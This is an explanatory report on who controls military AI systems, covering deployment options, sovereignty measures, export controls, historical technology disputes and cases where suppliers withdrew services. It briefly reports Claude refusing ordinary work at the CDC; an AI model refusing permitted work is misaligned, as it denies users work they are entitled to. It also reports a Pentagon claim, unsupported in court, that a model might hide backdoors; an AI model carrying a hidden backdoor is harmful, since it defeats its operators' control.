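# Who Controls Military AI: States, Allies and Companies

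## What it means for a state to control a military AI system

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that once took human judgement, such as sorting satellite images, summarising intercepted messages, suggesting targets or planning logistics. Most older systems did only one of these jobs. In recent years armed forces have added large language models, which are general-purpose systems that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can write, analyse and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. Private companies in very few countries build the most capable of these models, known as frontier models.

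A state has sovereignty over an AI system to the extent that it can run, change, restrict and keep using the system without another party's permission. Few states can do all four, and a state may be able to do only one. An army that owns a rifle can fire it without asking the manufacturer, but a language model may run on computers in another country, under that country's laws, and its maker may be able to replace it overnight.

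### The state, its suppliers and its allies

A state that uses a military AI system wants the best model available and the freedom to use it as it chooses. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided a lawsuit brought by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, includes this directive in its background. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backed the government in a related case, gives the reasoning in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*: a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even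 if it does not intend sabotage.

Suppliers want military contracts, but they also want to keep their model weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) can run the model. Some suppliers also want a say in how their models are used. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It kept them partly because it thought its model, Claude, was too unreliable for autonomous killing, and partly because of the company's founding purpose.

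Allied governments want the same models and the same freedom to use them, but their supplier is subject to another country's government. In June 2026 the US administration put Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the situation something that "can happen with overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

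### One model, four deployments

Take a defence ministry in a country allied with the United States. It wants an American company's model to summarise intelligence reports and draft supply plans, and it could get the model in four ways:

- Remote access: the weights stay on the supplier's computers in the United States, and ministry staff send text (prompts) over a network and receive answers.
- Hosting at home: an American cloud company runs the model in a data centre that it owns on the ministry's own territory.
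- An air-gapped copy: the supplier delivers closed weights, which the ministry may use but not publish, and they run on ministry computers with no connection to outside networks.
- Open weights: the supplier has published the weights for anyone to download, and the ministry runs them on chips it owns.

With the same weights and settings, the ministry gets the same quality of answer each time, but its dependence on other people varies a great deal. Examining the parts of the system separately helps show how.

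### The layers

Every military AI system needs chips. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. All four deployments depend on those factories. But chips the ministry already owns keep working after a dispute, so a ban on chip sales would mainly hinder repairs and expansion. Data centres also need power, cooling, network links and administrators, and anyone who holds the administrator's credentials can switch the machines off.

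The weights are a file that is easy to copy, and once the ministry has a working copy, the supplier cannot take it back in the way it can close an account. On their own, though, the weights are not connected to the ministry's maps, sensor feeds or chain of command. Integration software makes those connections and controls who may see what and who must approve an action. The best-known example is the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and supports targeting and command for US forces and NATO. A ministry that owns its weights but rents this software from abroad can still have its operations halted if it loses access to the software.

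Data includes the documents staff feed into the system, the prompts they write, the system's answers and the logs. Many procurement rules give too much weight to where this data is stored, since a foreign company can manage data that never leaves the country. Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, which requires data to stay in the country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it.

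An army needs to update its AI systems because enemies change their equipment and attackers find holes in software. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a Business Law Today article on Pentagon contracts, accordingly treats the ability to modify and upgrade an AI system as a requirement alongside its present capabilities. But each update from outside can introduce behaviour that the user did not choose, and Singh and Sengupta warn that a model that starts out sovereign can acquire foreign dependencies this way.

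Skilled people are the layer that planners most easily forget. When the Pentagon set out to remove Claude in March 2026, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who relied on Claude would take far longer.

### Measuring sovereignty

Much of the literature on "sovereign AI" treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. Singh and Sengupta, who both work at the consultancy Accenture, score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), meaning how far a model reflects local languages and values. Their index is a weighted sum:

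S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights add up to 1.

Spending on each pillar brings diminishing returns. Control over models gets a bonus, θ·D·C, in addition to what direct spending on models achieves. A country with both data (D) and compute (C) scores higher on models for the same spending, and the bonus vanishes if either is missing. The country also chooses how open to be to foreign technology, O. The benefits of openness, g·ln(1 + kO), level off as O increases, while the exposure risk, pO, rises steadily. If α is the weight on sovereignty and λ the sensitivity to risk, the best interior choice is O = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k. A government that fears dependence more (a higher λ) should open up less, but zero openness is rarely the best choice under this formula.

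The weighted sum has a flaw for military purposes. Suppose the ministry scores 0.9 on data, models and norms but 0.1 on compute. With equal weights its index is 0.7, even though a foreign data-centre operator can stop the whole system. It is also doubtful that the cost of exposure rises smoothly, since a cutoff happens all at once.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, written for buying civilian cloud services, deals with the first problem by setting a provider's overall level at the lowest it reaches on any of eight objectives. These include legal, data, operational, supply-chain and technological sovereignty, and each is graded from 0 (exclusive foreign control) to 4 (complete EU control). A weighted score is used only to rank the offers that meet the buyer's minimum. In its first tender the Commission set that minimum at level 2, at which a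 service keeps running after a break with the owner of the underlying technology but loses updates and security patches. The Commission concedes that level 4 is out of practical reach for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware.

The United States and China are not self-sufficient either. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* cites earlier work that found no nation can go entirely alone in AI, and recommends "managed interdependence", which means choosing which dependencies to accept. An armed force has less room to accept dependencies than a tax office does, because it may need the system most when another state disagrees with what it is doing.

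### Four kinds of control

Arguments about military AI often run together four different things.

The state where a supplier has its headquarters mainly holds the legal power over it. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The ministry in the example has no comparable power. It can sue under its contract and regulate the company's local subsidiary, but it cannot give orders to engineers in California.

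Physical possession means holding the machines and a copy of the weights. People often confuse it with having the machines in the country. If an American company runs the model in the ministry's capital, the government could send police to the building, but they could not log in to the computers. American law also applies to the company abroad. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold in other countries, and the Commission's guidance lists it among the risks a buyer should check.

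To operate a military AI system without the supplier, the ministry needs documentation, trained administrators, spare parts and the right to make repairs, in addition to the system itself. If only the supplier's technicians know how to restart an air-gapped copy, the ministry does not control that copy in practice, even though it possesses it.

Authority over permitted uses normally comes from a contract or licence. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, make this authority central to their definition of control. They say a state has "decision sovereignty" if it controls which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. A state can have a human operator in the loop and still lack all of this control if a supplier has already fixed the options on the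 screen. The paper is a conceptual argument for Wei and Shu's own design, in which models are replaceable parts, and it includes no experiment. But its list of ways suppliers gain influence is useful for examining the four deployments. A supplier can write restrictions into a model or its terms, change the version, withdraw the service, or keep the user from seeing why the system behaved as it did. Users may also get used to a model's limits and plan around them.

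An air gap prevents a supplier from changing a model's version without notice or suddenly withdrawing it, but it does not remove tendencies or refusals that training has built into the weights. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals when it used the commercial version of Claude for its work, and Anthropic had to help resolve the problem.

| Deployment | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who can see the data | Who can withhold updates |
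|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The supplier, or its government by ordering the supplier to act | The supplier, at any time unless the contract fixes a version | The supplier, within the limits of its contract and design; its government through legal demands | The supplier and its government |
| Foreign company's data centre at home | The operator and its home government; the host state by seizing the site | The operator, with new versions from the supplier | The operator, unless technical barriers prevent it; its home government through laws that reach abroad | The supplier, the operator and their government |
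| Air-gapped closed weights | The ministry, and any contractor that runs the machines | The ministry can replace the model; its right to retrain it depends on the contract | The ministry and that contractor | The supplier and its government |
| Open weights on the ministry's chips | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry | The publisher, for its own later versions; anyone else may offer improvements |

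Claude's deployment on Pentagon systems is the best-documented case of a closed-weight model that its developer cannot access or change after delivery. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. It cannot then enter the system, alter the model, shut it down or read the prompts. A deployed model does not change, so Anthropic must train a new one to update it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the new model before approving it. The two remaining restrictions on use were "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically.

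The Pentagon had argued the opposite. In the memorandum that justified declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from defence systems on security grounds, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter the model during operations, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. The court found nothing in the record to show that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. It took its account of the technology from Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut, rather than from an independent technical inspection. Whether Anthropic could turn the model off was also only part of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that judges at a hearing in a parallel case in Washington dwelt on the unpredictability of AI models and the government's distrust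 of the vendor. That court ruled for the government on 25 September 2026, under a different statute, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists Anthropic's request for a rehearing as pending in November. A buyer that holds the weights knows who can turn the model off, but nobody can yet certify how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, so a buyer that distrusts the maker will still worry about the model's behaviour.

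### Two meanings of "classified"

Officials use the word "classified" for two separate procedures. In the first, a government marks information as secret or top secret and restricts it to people, companies and computers that it has cleared. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude needed separate authorisations even for sensitive but unclassified government data. In the second, which belongs to trade law, a government puts a product on a list of things that need a licence before they go to foreigners. Neither status implies the other. A model on a top-secret network may be closely related to one that students use for homework, and a product that any American can buy may need a licence to leave the country.

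The United States runs two such licensing regimes, which JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade* compares. The State Department enforces the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover munitions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses.

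An export in this sense can take place entirely within the United States. Suppose the ministry sends an engineer to the supplier's office in California, and someone there shows her controlled source code. American law treats this as an export to her home country, called a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists exemptions for US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected persons such as refugees, and for research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. According to the Bureau's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to ship the same technology to the engineer's country. AI companies hire from all over the world, so a new export control on a model can apply to their own staff.

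The munitions rules contain a parallel provision for technical data, but they go further by also treating a defence service performed for a foreign person as an export, wherever it takes place (*22 C.F.R. § 120.50*). If the ministry's air-gapped system fell under those rules, an American technician who flew in to repair it could need US government approval first.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the most influential account of how one state acquires this sort of hold over others. It describes the world economy as a set of networks of nodes (a bank, an internet exchange) and the ties between them. These networks tend to become uneven because newcomers connect to nodes that already have many ties, a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and the operators of busy nodes learn faster than those of quiet ones. A few hubs end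 up carrying most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them.

A state with legal power over a network hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can see everybody. The state can also shut others out of the hub or punish them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

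Besides jurisdiction over the hub, the state needs laws and agencies suited to the purpose, as Farrell and Newman's two case histories illustrate. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could monitor those messages and cut countries off from the network. On the internet, the United States could collect foreigners' data from companies on its soil even over its allies' objections, but it had no legal means to make those companies cut other countries off.

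With remote access, the ministry's model supplier is a hub of this type, because the prompts pass through its computers and it can close the account. In June 2026 the US government used export controls as the legal instrument it had lacked for the internet, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compared the government's new position to China's over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. The theory fits an air-gapped copy less well, because Farrell and Newman wrote about flows, and a file already stored at the ministry no longer moves through a hub. The remaining leverage is over the next version of the model and the next delivery of chips.

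Farrell and Newman also describe when the strategy fails. Oil has so many sellers that no one controls a point that all of it must pass through. A country that trades little has little to lose from being cut off. States that have suffered a cutoff, or fear one, start to build alternatives to the hub. They think the greatest danger to American power would come from allies, who have the means to build such alternatives.

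Chips may already offer an example. An analysis in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening US controls on chips and chip-making equipment failed to open a lasting gap with China and may have sped up the erosion of the American lead. It cites OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that people use substitutes, but weaker evidence that the controls caused the shift, since Chinese firms had their own reasons to publish cheap models. Developers choosing a model for an app also have few of a defence ministry's worries.

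The Council on Foreign Relations says users outside the United States must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open ones, largely Chinese, that are a step behind and carry their own risks. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, notes that China has chokepoints too, such as rare earths. If the ministry downloads a Chinese model, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off, but the ministry must decide how far to trust weights that a rival's companies trained, and it will still need American-designed chips.

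## 1946–2009: Earlier disputes over nuclear secrets, encryption, satellite navigation and fighter software

Long before language models, US allies worried about relying on technology that the US government could withhold, and American researchers and companies worried about what it would let them share. Four disputes between 1946 and 2009 show how such conflicts can develop, though none is a close match for AI.

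### Nuclear secrets

British and Canadian scientists contributed to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act. According to UK Defence Journal, the Act ended nuclear cooperation with all other countries, including Britain and Canada, from 1 January 1947.

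Britain had relied on an assurance from the US executive branch, which Congress overrode by statute. Because of wartime secrecy, Congress did not know what the executive had promised. Senator Brien McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that if the Senate had seen the agreement with Britain, "there would have been no McMahon Act", according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

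Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952. After years of negotiation, Britain and the United States signed a treaty on 3 July 1958 to exchange nuclear defence information, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. The treaty lets them share classified information to improve each other's ability to design and make nuclear weapons. The journal *Disarmament Diplomacy* reports that it also covers delivery systems and training.

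The timing is consistent with Britain regaining access by proving it could manage alone, but the break in cooperation may have been less complete than the law suggests. A blog essay, Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), argues that close cooperation continued unofficially for all twelve years. Britain also started with scientists who had worked on the American bomb, an advantage few countries shut out of a technology have.

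### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies dominated the subject for most of its history, and into the 1990s the United States licensed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the State Department told him that he needed a licence to "export" his academic paper, his source code (the program as people write and read it) and even his instructions in plain English. The department did not concede that the paper was exempt until after he had sued.

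In December 1996 President Bill Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which licenses dual-use goods. Encryption still got harsher treatment than other software. Putting encryption source code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the author took precautions against it. The same code needed a licence on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. An exception for software that foreigners could already get elsewhere did not apply to encryption. Officials judged each application against "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They could refer it to the president with no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

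The government had a serious reason for the rules, since American intelligence agencies read foreign communications and wider use of good encryption would make that harder. But two of the three appeal judges found that the rules amounted to a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, with almost no limit on officials' discretion. They relied on the fact that people read source code and use it to express ideas. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the court did not extend this protection to all software.

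The ruling ceased to be a precedent in September 1999, when the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government promised new rules, and in January 2000 it created an exemption for publicly available encryption source code. It is hard to say how much Bernstein contributed to this change, because businesses also wanted looser rules. The National Association of Manufacturers, a coalition of Silicon Valley software firms and the encryption company RSA Data Security joined briefs in the case. Online shopping was growing, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) called encryption one of the most sensitive areas in both exports and e-commerce.

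### Satellite navigation

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), which became fully operational in 1995. *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications* (Lindström and Gasparini, 2003) explains how the United States kept the best accuracy for itself. The satellites broadcast a precise signal, which the military can encrypt, and a coarser one for everybody else. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States also added deliberate errors to the satellites' clocks and the orbital data they broadcast, so a civilian receiver was typically wrong by about 100 metres instead of about 10. Civilian users corrected much of this error with ground stations, and the United States stopped adding the errors in May 2000.

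By then Europe had approved Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. Fear that Washington might switch off GPS had been a driving political motive since the mid-1990s, according to SpaceNews. One estimate put the cost of an outage to European economies at €130 million to €500 million a day. In 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, said that without Galileo the EU would become an "industrial and economic vassal of the United States", according to Aviation Today (2002).

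American officials found this hard to believe. The State Department saw "no compelling need for Galileo", Times Higher Education reported in *'No need' for Galileo, says US* (2002). The Washington think tank CSIS described the chance of a shut-off for Europe as nil, and said Americans suspected that Europe really wanted commercial advantage or some control over US military activity. An early Brookings paper doubted the threat on practical grounds. The satellites serve the whole Earth, so the United States could not turn them off over one region alone, and a shut-off would hurt its own economy as well as its target's.

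Lindström and Gasparini also thought the technical case for Galileo was weaker than the European Commission claimed, since planned improvements to GPS and its Russian counterpart would meet most civilian needs. They gave more weight to jobs, industrial skills and greater independence in foreign policy. The possibility of a GPS shut-off helped win support for Galileo, but Europe had several other reasons to build it.

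The argument over Galileo's signal frequencies is a less famous part of the dispute, but it is more instructive for AI. The Commission planned to put one of Galileo's encrypted government signals on the same frequencies as the new American military signal, using the same modulation. The United States would then be unable to jam the European signal without seriously degrading its own. Washington objected that an enemy who got hold of Galileo receivers could use them against American and NATO troops. The Commission defended its choice on grounds of performance, but it also wanted to stop the United States from jamming European government users unilaterally. They were still arguing in March 2003.

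### The F-35's software

Britain chose to stay dependent on the United States and negotiate terms. The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with money from eight partner countries, including Britain, which committed $2 billion in 2001. Adding a missile to the aircraft or changing how its systems behave requires the source code or help from someone who has it.

In March 2006 British and Australian officials told Congress that they would not sign the programme's next agreement without the technology to operate and sustain their aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. Lord Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, told the Daily Telegraph that the Americans could in effect "switch off" jets whose software Britain did not control, according to the blogger jeremy (2006) in *U.S. Refuses to Hand Over Fighter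 Source Code to UK*. In May President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft and so keep "operational sovereignty". They left the details for later, as Warwick reported from Washington. The House of Commons Defence Committee was sceptical and wanted the ministry to put most of its effort into an alternative aircraft if firm guarantees did not arrive by the end of the year, according to FlightGlobal.

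Drayson signed on 12 December 2006, saying that he had "the necessary assurances". Three years later, an American programme official told Reuters that the United States would not give the source code to any partner. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* quotes him: "That includes everybody." An American facility would write and distribute the upgrades. According to Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*, the British ministry replied that it had the data it needed for now and was confident of getting the rest.

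People working on the project were less sure. Moore, Ito and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime*, gathered the views of 16 British officials and industry representatives. One company said it was getting all the code it needed. Another had never been given access to the software and expected that, when something failed, it would not fully understand what the systems were doing. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the Defence Committee, said Britain needed the code to upgrade its aircraft without American approval and to fit the European Meteor missile. The sample is small and mostly anonymous, so it is better evidence of what people feared than of what the agreements allowed.

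The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) found that the Ministry of Defence had built four of the five facilities it needs to use its F-35s whenever and wherever it chooses. To save money, it had put off the fifth, which checks that the aircraft are still stealthy, until the 2030s. Meteor and another British-backed missile, both due by December 2024, will not be in full service until the early 2030s. The auditors blame this delay on poor work by suppliers, the ministry's contracts and the low priority the international programme gave Meteor. They do not cite a refusal to share code as a cause. In 2024 the fleet's availability for at least one type of mission was about half the ministry's target, largely because Britain was short of engineers and the whole programme was short of spare parts.

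UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms operational independence of F-35 fleet* reports no evidence of the "kill switch" that worried Drayson, though the aircraft rely on networked logistics software. Britain can apparently fly its F-35s without asking Washington, but it has to wait its turn for upgrades and parts. A ministry with an air-gapped copy of a closed model would be in a similar position.

### Making private research secret

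The Atomic Energy Act also gave the US government an unusual power over people in the United States. Officials have to mark most information before it counts as classified, but nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is produced, so lawyers call it "born secret". The definition in the 1954 version of the law covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The law applies equally to university physicists, private companies and government laboratories.

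Mark and Scher note in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that only one court has directly considered whether this is constitutional. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, and no higher court ruled on the question.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies may inspect patent applications. If an agency finds that publishing one would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor may claim compensation. An inventor who publishes anyway risks losing the patent and going to prison. The Act would cover little of the most valuable AI research, because companies that keep their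 training methods as trade secrets don't need to file for patents.

Mark and Scher, who work at two AI safety organisations, consider a law modelled on the nuclear one. Agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research, including private research, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. The purpose would be to keep the methods behind dangerous systems from rogue actors and rival states. They call the policy sound but do not say it should take priority over others.

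Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, also described the legal problems. No agency has this power today, and Congress would have to pass a law granting it, because the Supreme Court expects explicit authorisation for regulation of such importance. The law would also need to exempt the agency from ordinary procedure, under which approval just to collect standard information from AI companies can take 208 days. The larger obstacle is free speech. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government could point to actual bombs when it defended nuclear secrecy, but Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI.

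Secrecy has some historical support. In 1940 physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. But very few people knew the American result, and many more people do AI research. Mark and Scher accept that the physical barriers to building AI are much lower than those to building a bomb. They see this as a reason for strict classification, but it is also a reason to expect classification to fail, since someone who learned a secret method could more easily use it.

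Their analysis distinguishes a model's weights from the algorithms used to train it. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, as the Bernstein judges thought it protected source code, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. It probably doesn't protect weights, because they are instructions for a machine and nobody reads them as an argument. If this is right, the government could restrict the release of weights more easily than the publication of a paper explaining how to produce them.

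### Where the comparisons break down

The 1946 Act shut foreigners out of a government programme that had no customers. A similar ban on AI models would cost private companies revenue, giving them the same reason to resist that software firms had in the 1990s. But the AI companies' interests are more divided. Encryption firms wanted their products to spread, while the leading AI companies want to sell access abroad and keep their model weights secret. They may therefore welcome government help in protecting the weights but oppose government limits on which customers they can serve.

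Bernstein's program was short enough to print, and once it was released, anyone with an ordinary computer could use it. An open-weight model is just as hard to recall after release, but running a large one takes specialised chips, whose sale a government may still control.

Like remote access to an AI model, GPS is a service that one operator provides to users all over the world. But GPS satellites broadcast to everyone at once, which gave Europe some protection because a general shut-off would have hurt Americans too. An AI company can close one ministry's account without affecting its millions of other users.

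Britain had bargaining power over the F-35 that most buyers of AI lack. British companies make at least 15 percent of each aircraft by value, and 38 British officials work inside the programme's office in Washington. A ministry that subscribes to a language model usually gives its maker nothing of value except the fee. Delays also hurt the ministry more, because a model that stops receiving updates can fall behind its rivals within months, while a fighter without its newest missile remains useful for years.

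## 2017–2025: Cases in which a supplier or its government withdrew a service

Europe never lost GPS and Britain can still fly its F-35s, so both arguments were mostly about what the United States might do. In five more recent cases, a supplier or its government did withdraw a service. Companies made the decision in three, which involved drone footage, satellite internet in Ukraine and an Israeli intelligence unit's cloud storage. US government actions led to the other two, which involved satellite images for Ukraine and an international prosecutor's email.

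### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The tools helped people detect and identify targets in the footage. The deal was part of a push by Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, to win government customers, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

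Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April. By June, the letter had more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 people had resigned, according to Firstpost. The protesters thought the technology was too new for lethal situations. Executives replied that the tools did non-offensive work and would help save lives.

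On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it. Any supplier can decline to renew a contract. The Pentagon did not lose the service immediately and had nine months to find other suppliers. Project Maven continued without Google, and its name survives in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO later bought.

The protest's long-term effect is less clear. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts. The company then renounced AI work on weapons, but by May 2026 it had a new AI contract with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the staff's leverage now looked limited. Employees can evidently end a military contract, but one success in 2018 is weak evidence that they usually can.

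### Starlink near Kherson

Ukraine's armed forces rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, to communicate and to operate drones and artillery. A Starlink antenna on a sea drone lets operators steer it and watch video to classify targets, as an analyst at the London think tank RUSI explained in its *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

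In September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk reportedly told a senior engineer in California to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, a region north of the Black Sea. The claim comes from a Reuters investigation, which Deccan Herald carried as *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to *Reuters*, Liza Brovko's summary of the investigation for the Ukrainian site Babel. The outage affected the area around Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*.

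Unlike GPS, Starlink exchanges data with individual terminals, so SpaceX can disconnect one district and leave the rest of the country online.

The length of the outage is uncertain. A Reuters photograph shows residents using a Starlink terminal in central Kherson on 12 November, after the Russians had retreated, so the city had service within about two months of the order. The troops seem to have had no ready substitute, because Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that the order left them without communications and blinded their drones.

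Euromaidan Press also says that Musk feared nuclear escalation, and that the shutdown kept Ukrainian forces from surrounding the Russians. The evidence for the order comes from three unnamed people who spoke almost three years after the event. The order's military effect is even harder to establish, because an encirclement can fail for many reasons. But if the account is right, the head of a company acted on a judgement about nuclear risk that governments normally make.

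### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the calls came from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* mentions thousands of calls, while Amnesty International describes a system that collected, replayed and analysed millions.

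Microsoft reviewed the Israeli defence ministry's use of its services without opening the ministry's files. Its president, Brad Smith (2025), told staff on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's account. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services, citing its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Smith gave no date for restoring the subscriptions.

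The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement, according to extracts from The Guardian on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's questions about this.

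Critics also dispute how far Microsoft went. Smith said the company would keep protecting Israel's cybersecurity, and Amnesty International points out that it still supplies the ministry with other products, including for military purposes. But the digital rights group EFF notes that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business later left amid the controversy, and takes this as a sign that a company can hold itself to its own standards, even if incompletely.

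Smith conceded that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A cloud supplier may therefore not notice that a customer is breaking its terms until somebody leaks the information. Once Microsoft investigated, however, its own business records gave it enough evidence to act. Even if a ministry encrypted everything it stored abroad, its supplier would still have records of how much it stored and which AI services it paid for.

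Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to offer its customers. A few months later, the Pentagon rejected similar reasoning from Anthropic.

### Israel's Project Nimbus contract

Israel had already tried to rule out this kind of withdrawal with two other suppliers, Google and Amazon, which won an Israeli government cloud contract called Project Nimbus in 2021. An investigation by the magazine +972, reprinted in The Wire, drew on leaked papers from the Israeli finance ministry, including a final version of the contract. According to these papers, the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. They also may not suspend or withdraw access, according to further extracts from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and the ban covers security services and military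 units as well as civilian agencies.

Another reported term, the "winking mechanism", is a secret signal by which the companies would tell Israel that they had handed its data to a foreign court. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Google spokesperson called the idea "categorically wrong" and said that the company had been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern the contract. The spokesperson did not specify which terms. A year earlier, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) had reported that Google's general terms of service do not cover the deal. Google's statement and the leaked papers could both be accurate if Nimbus has its own terms.

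If the ban works as reported, Unit 8200's plan made sense because it would move the data from a company that had enforced its terms to one that had promised Israel not to enforce its own. Nobody has confirmed that the transfer took place or that Nimbus would cover it.

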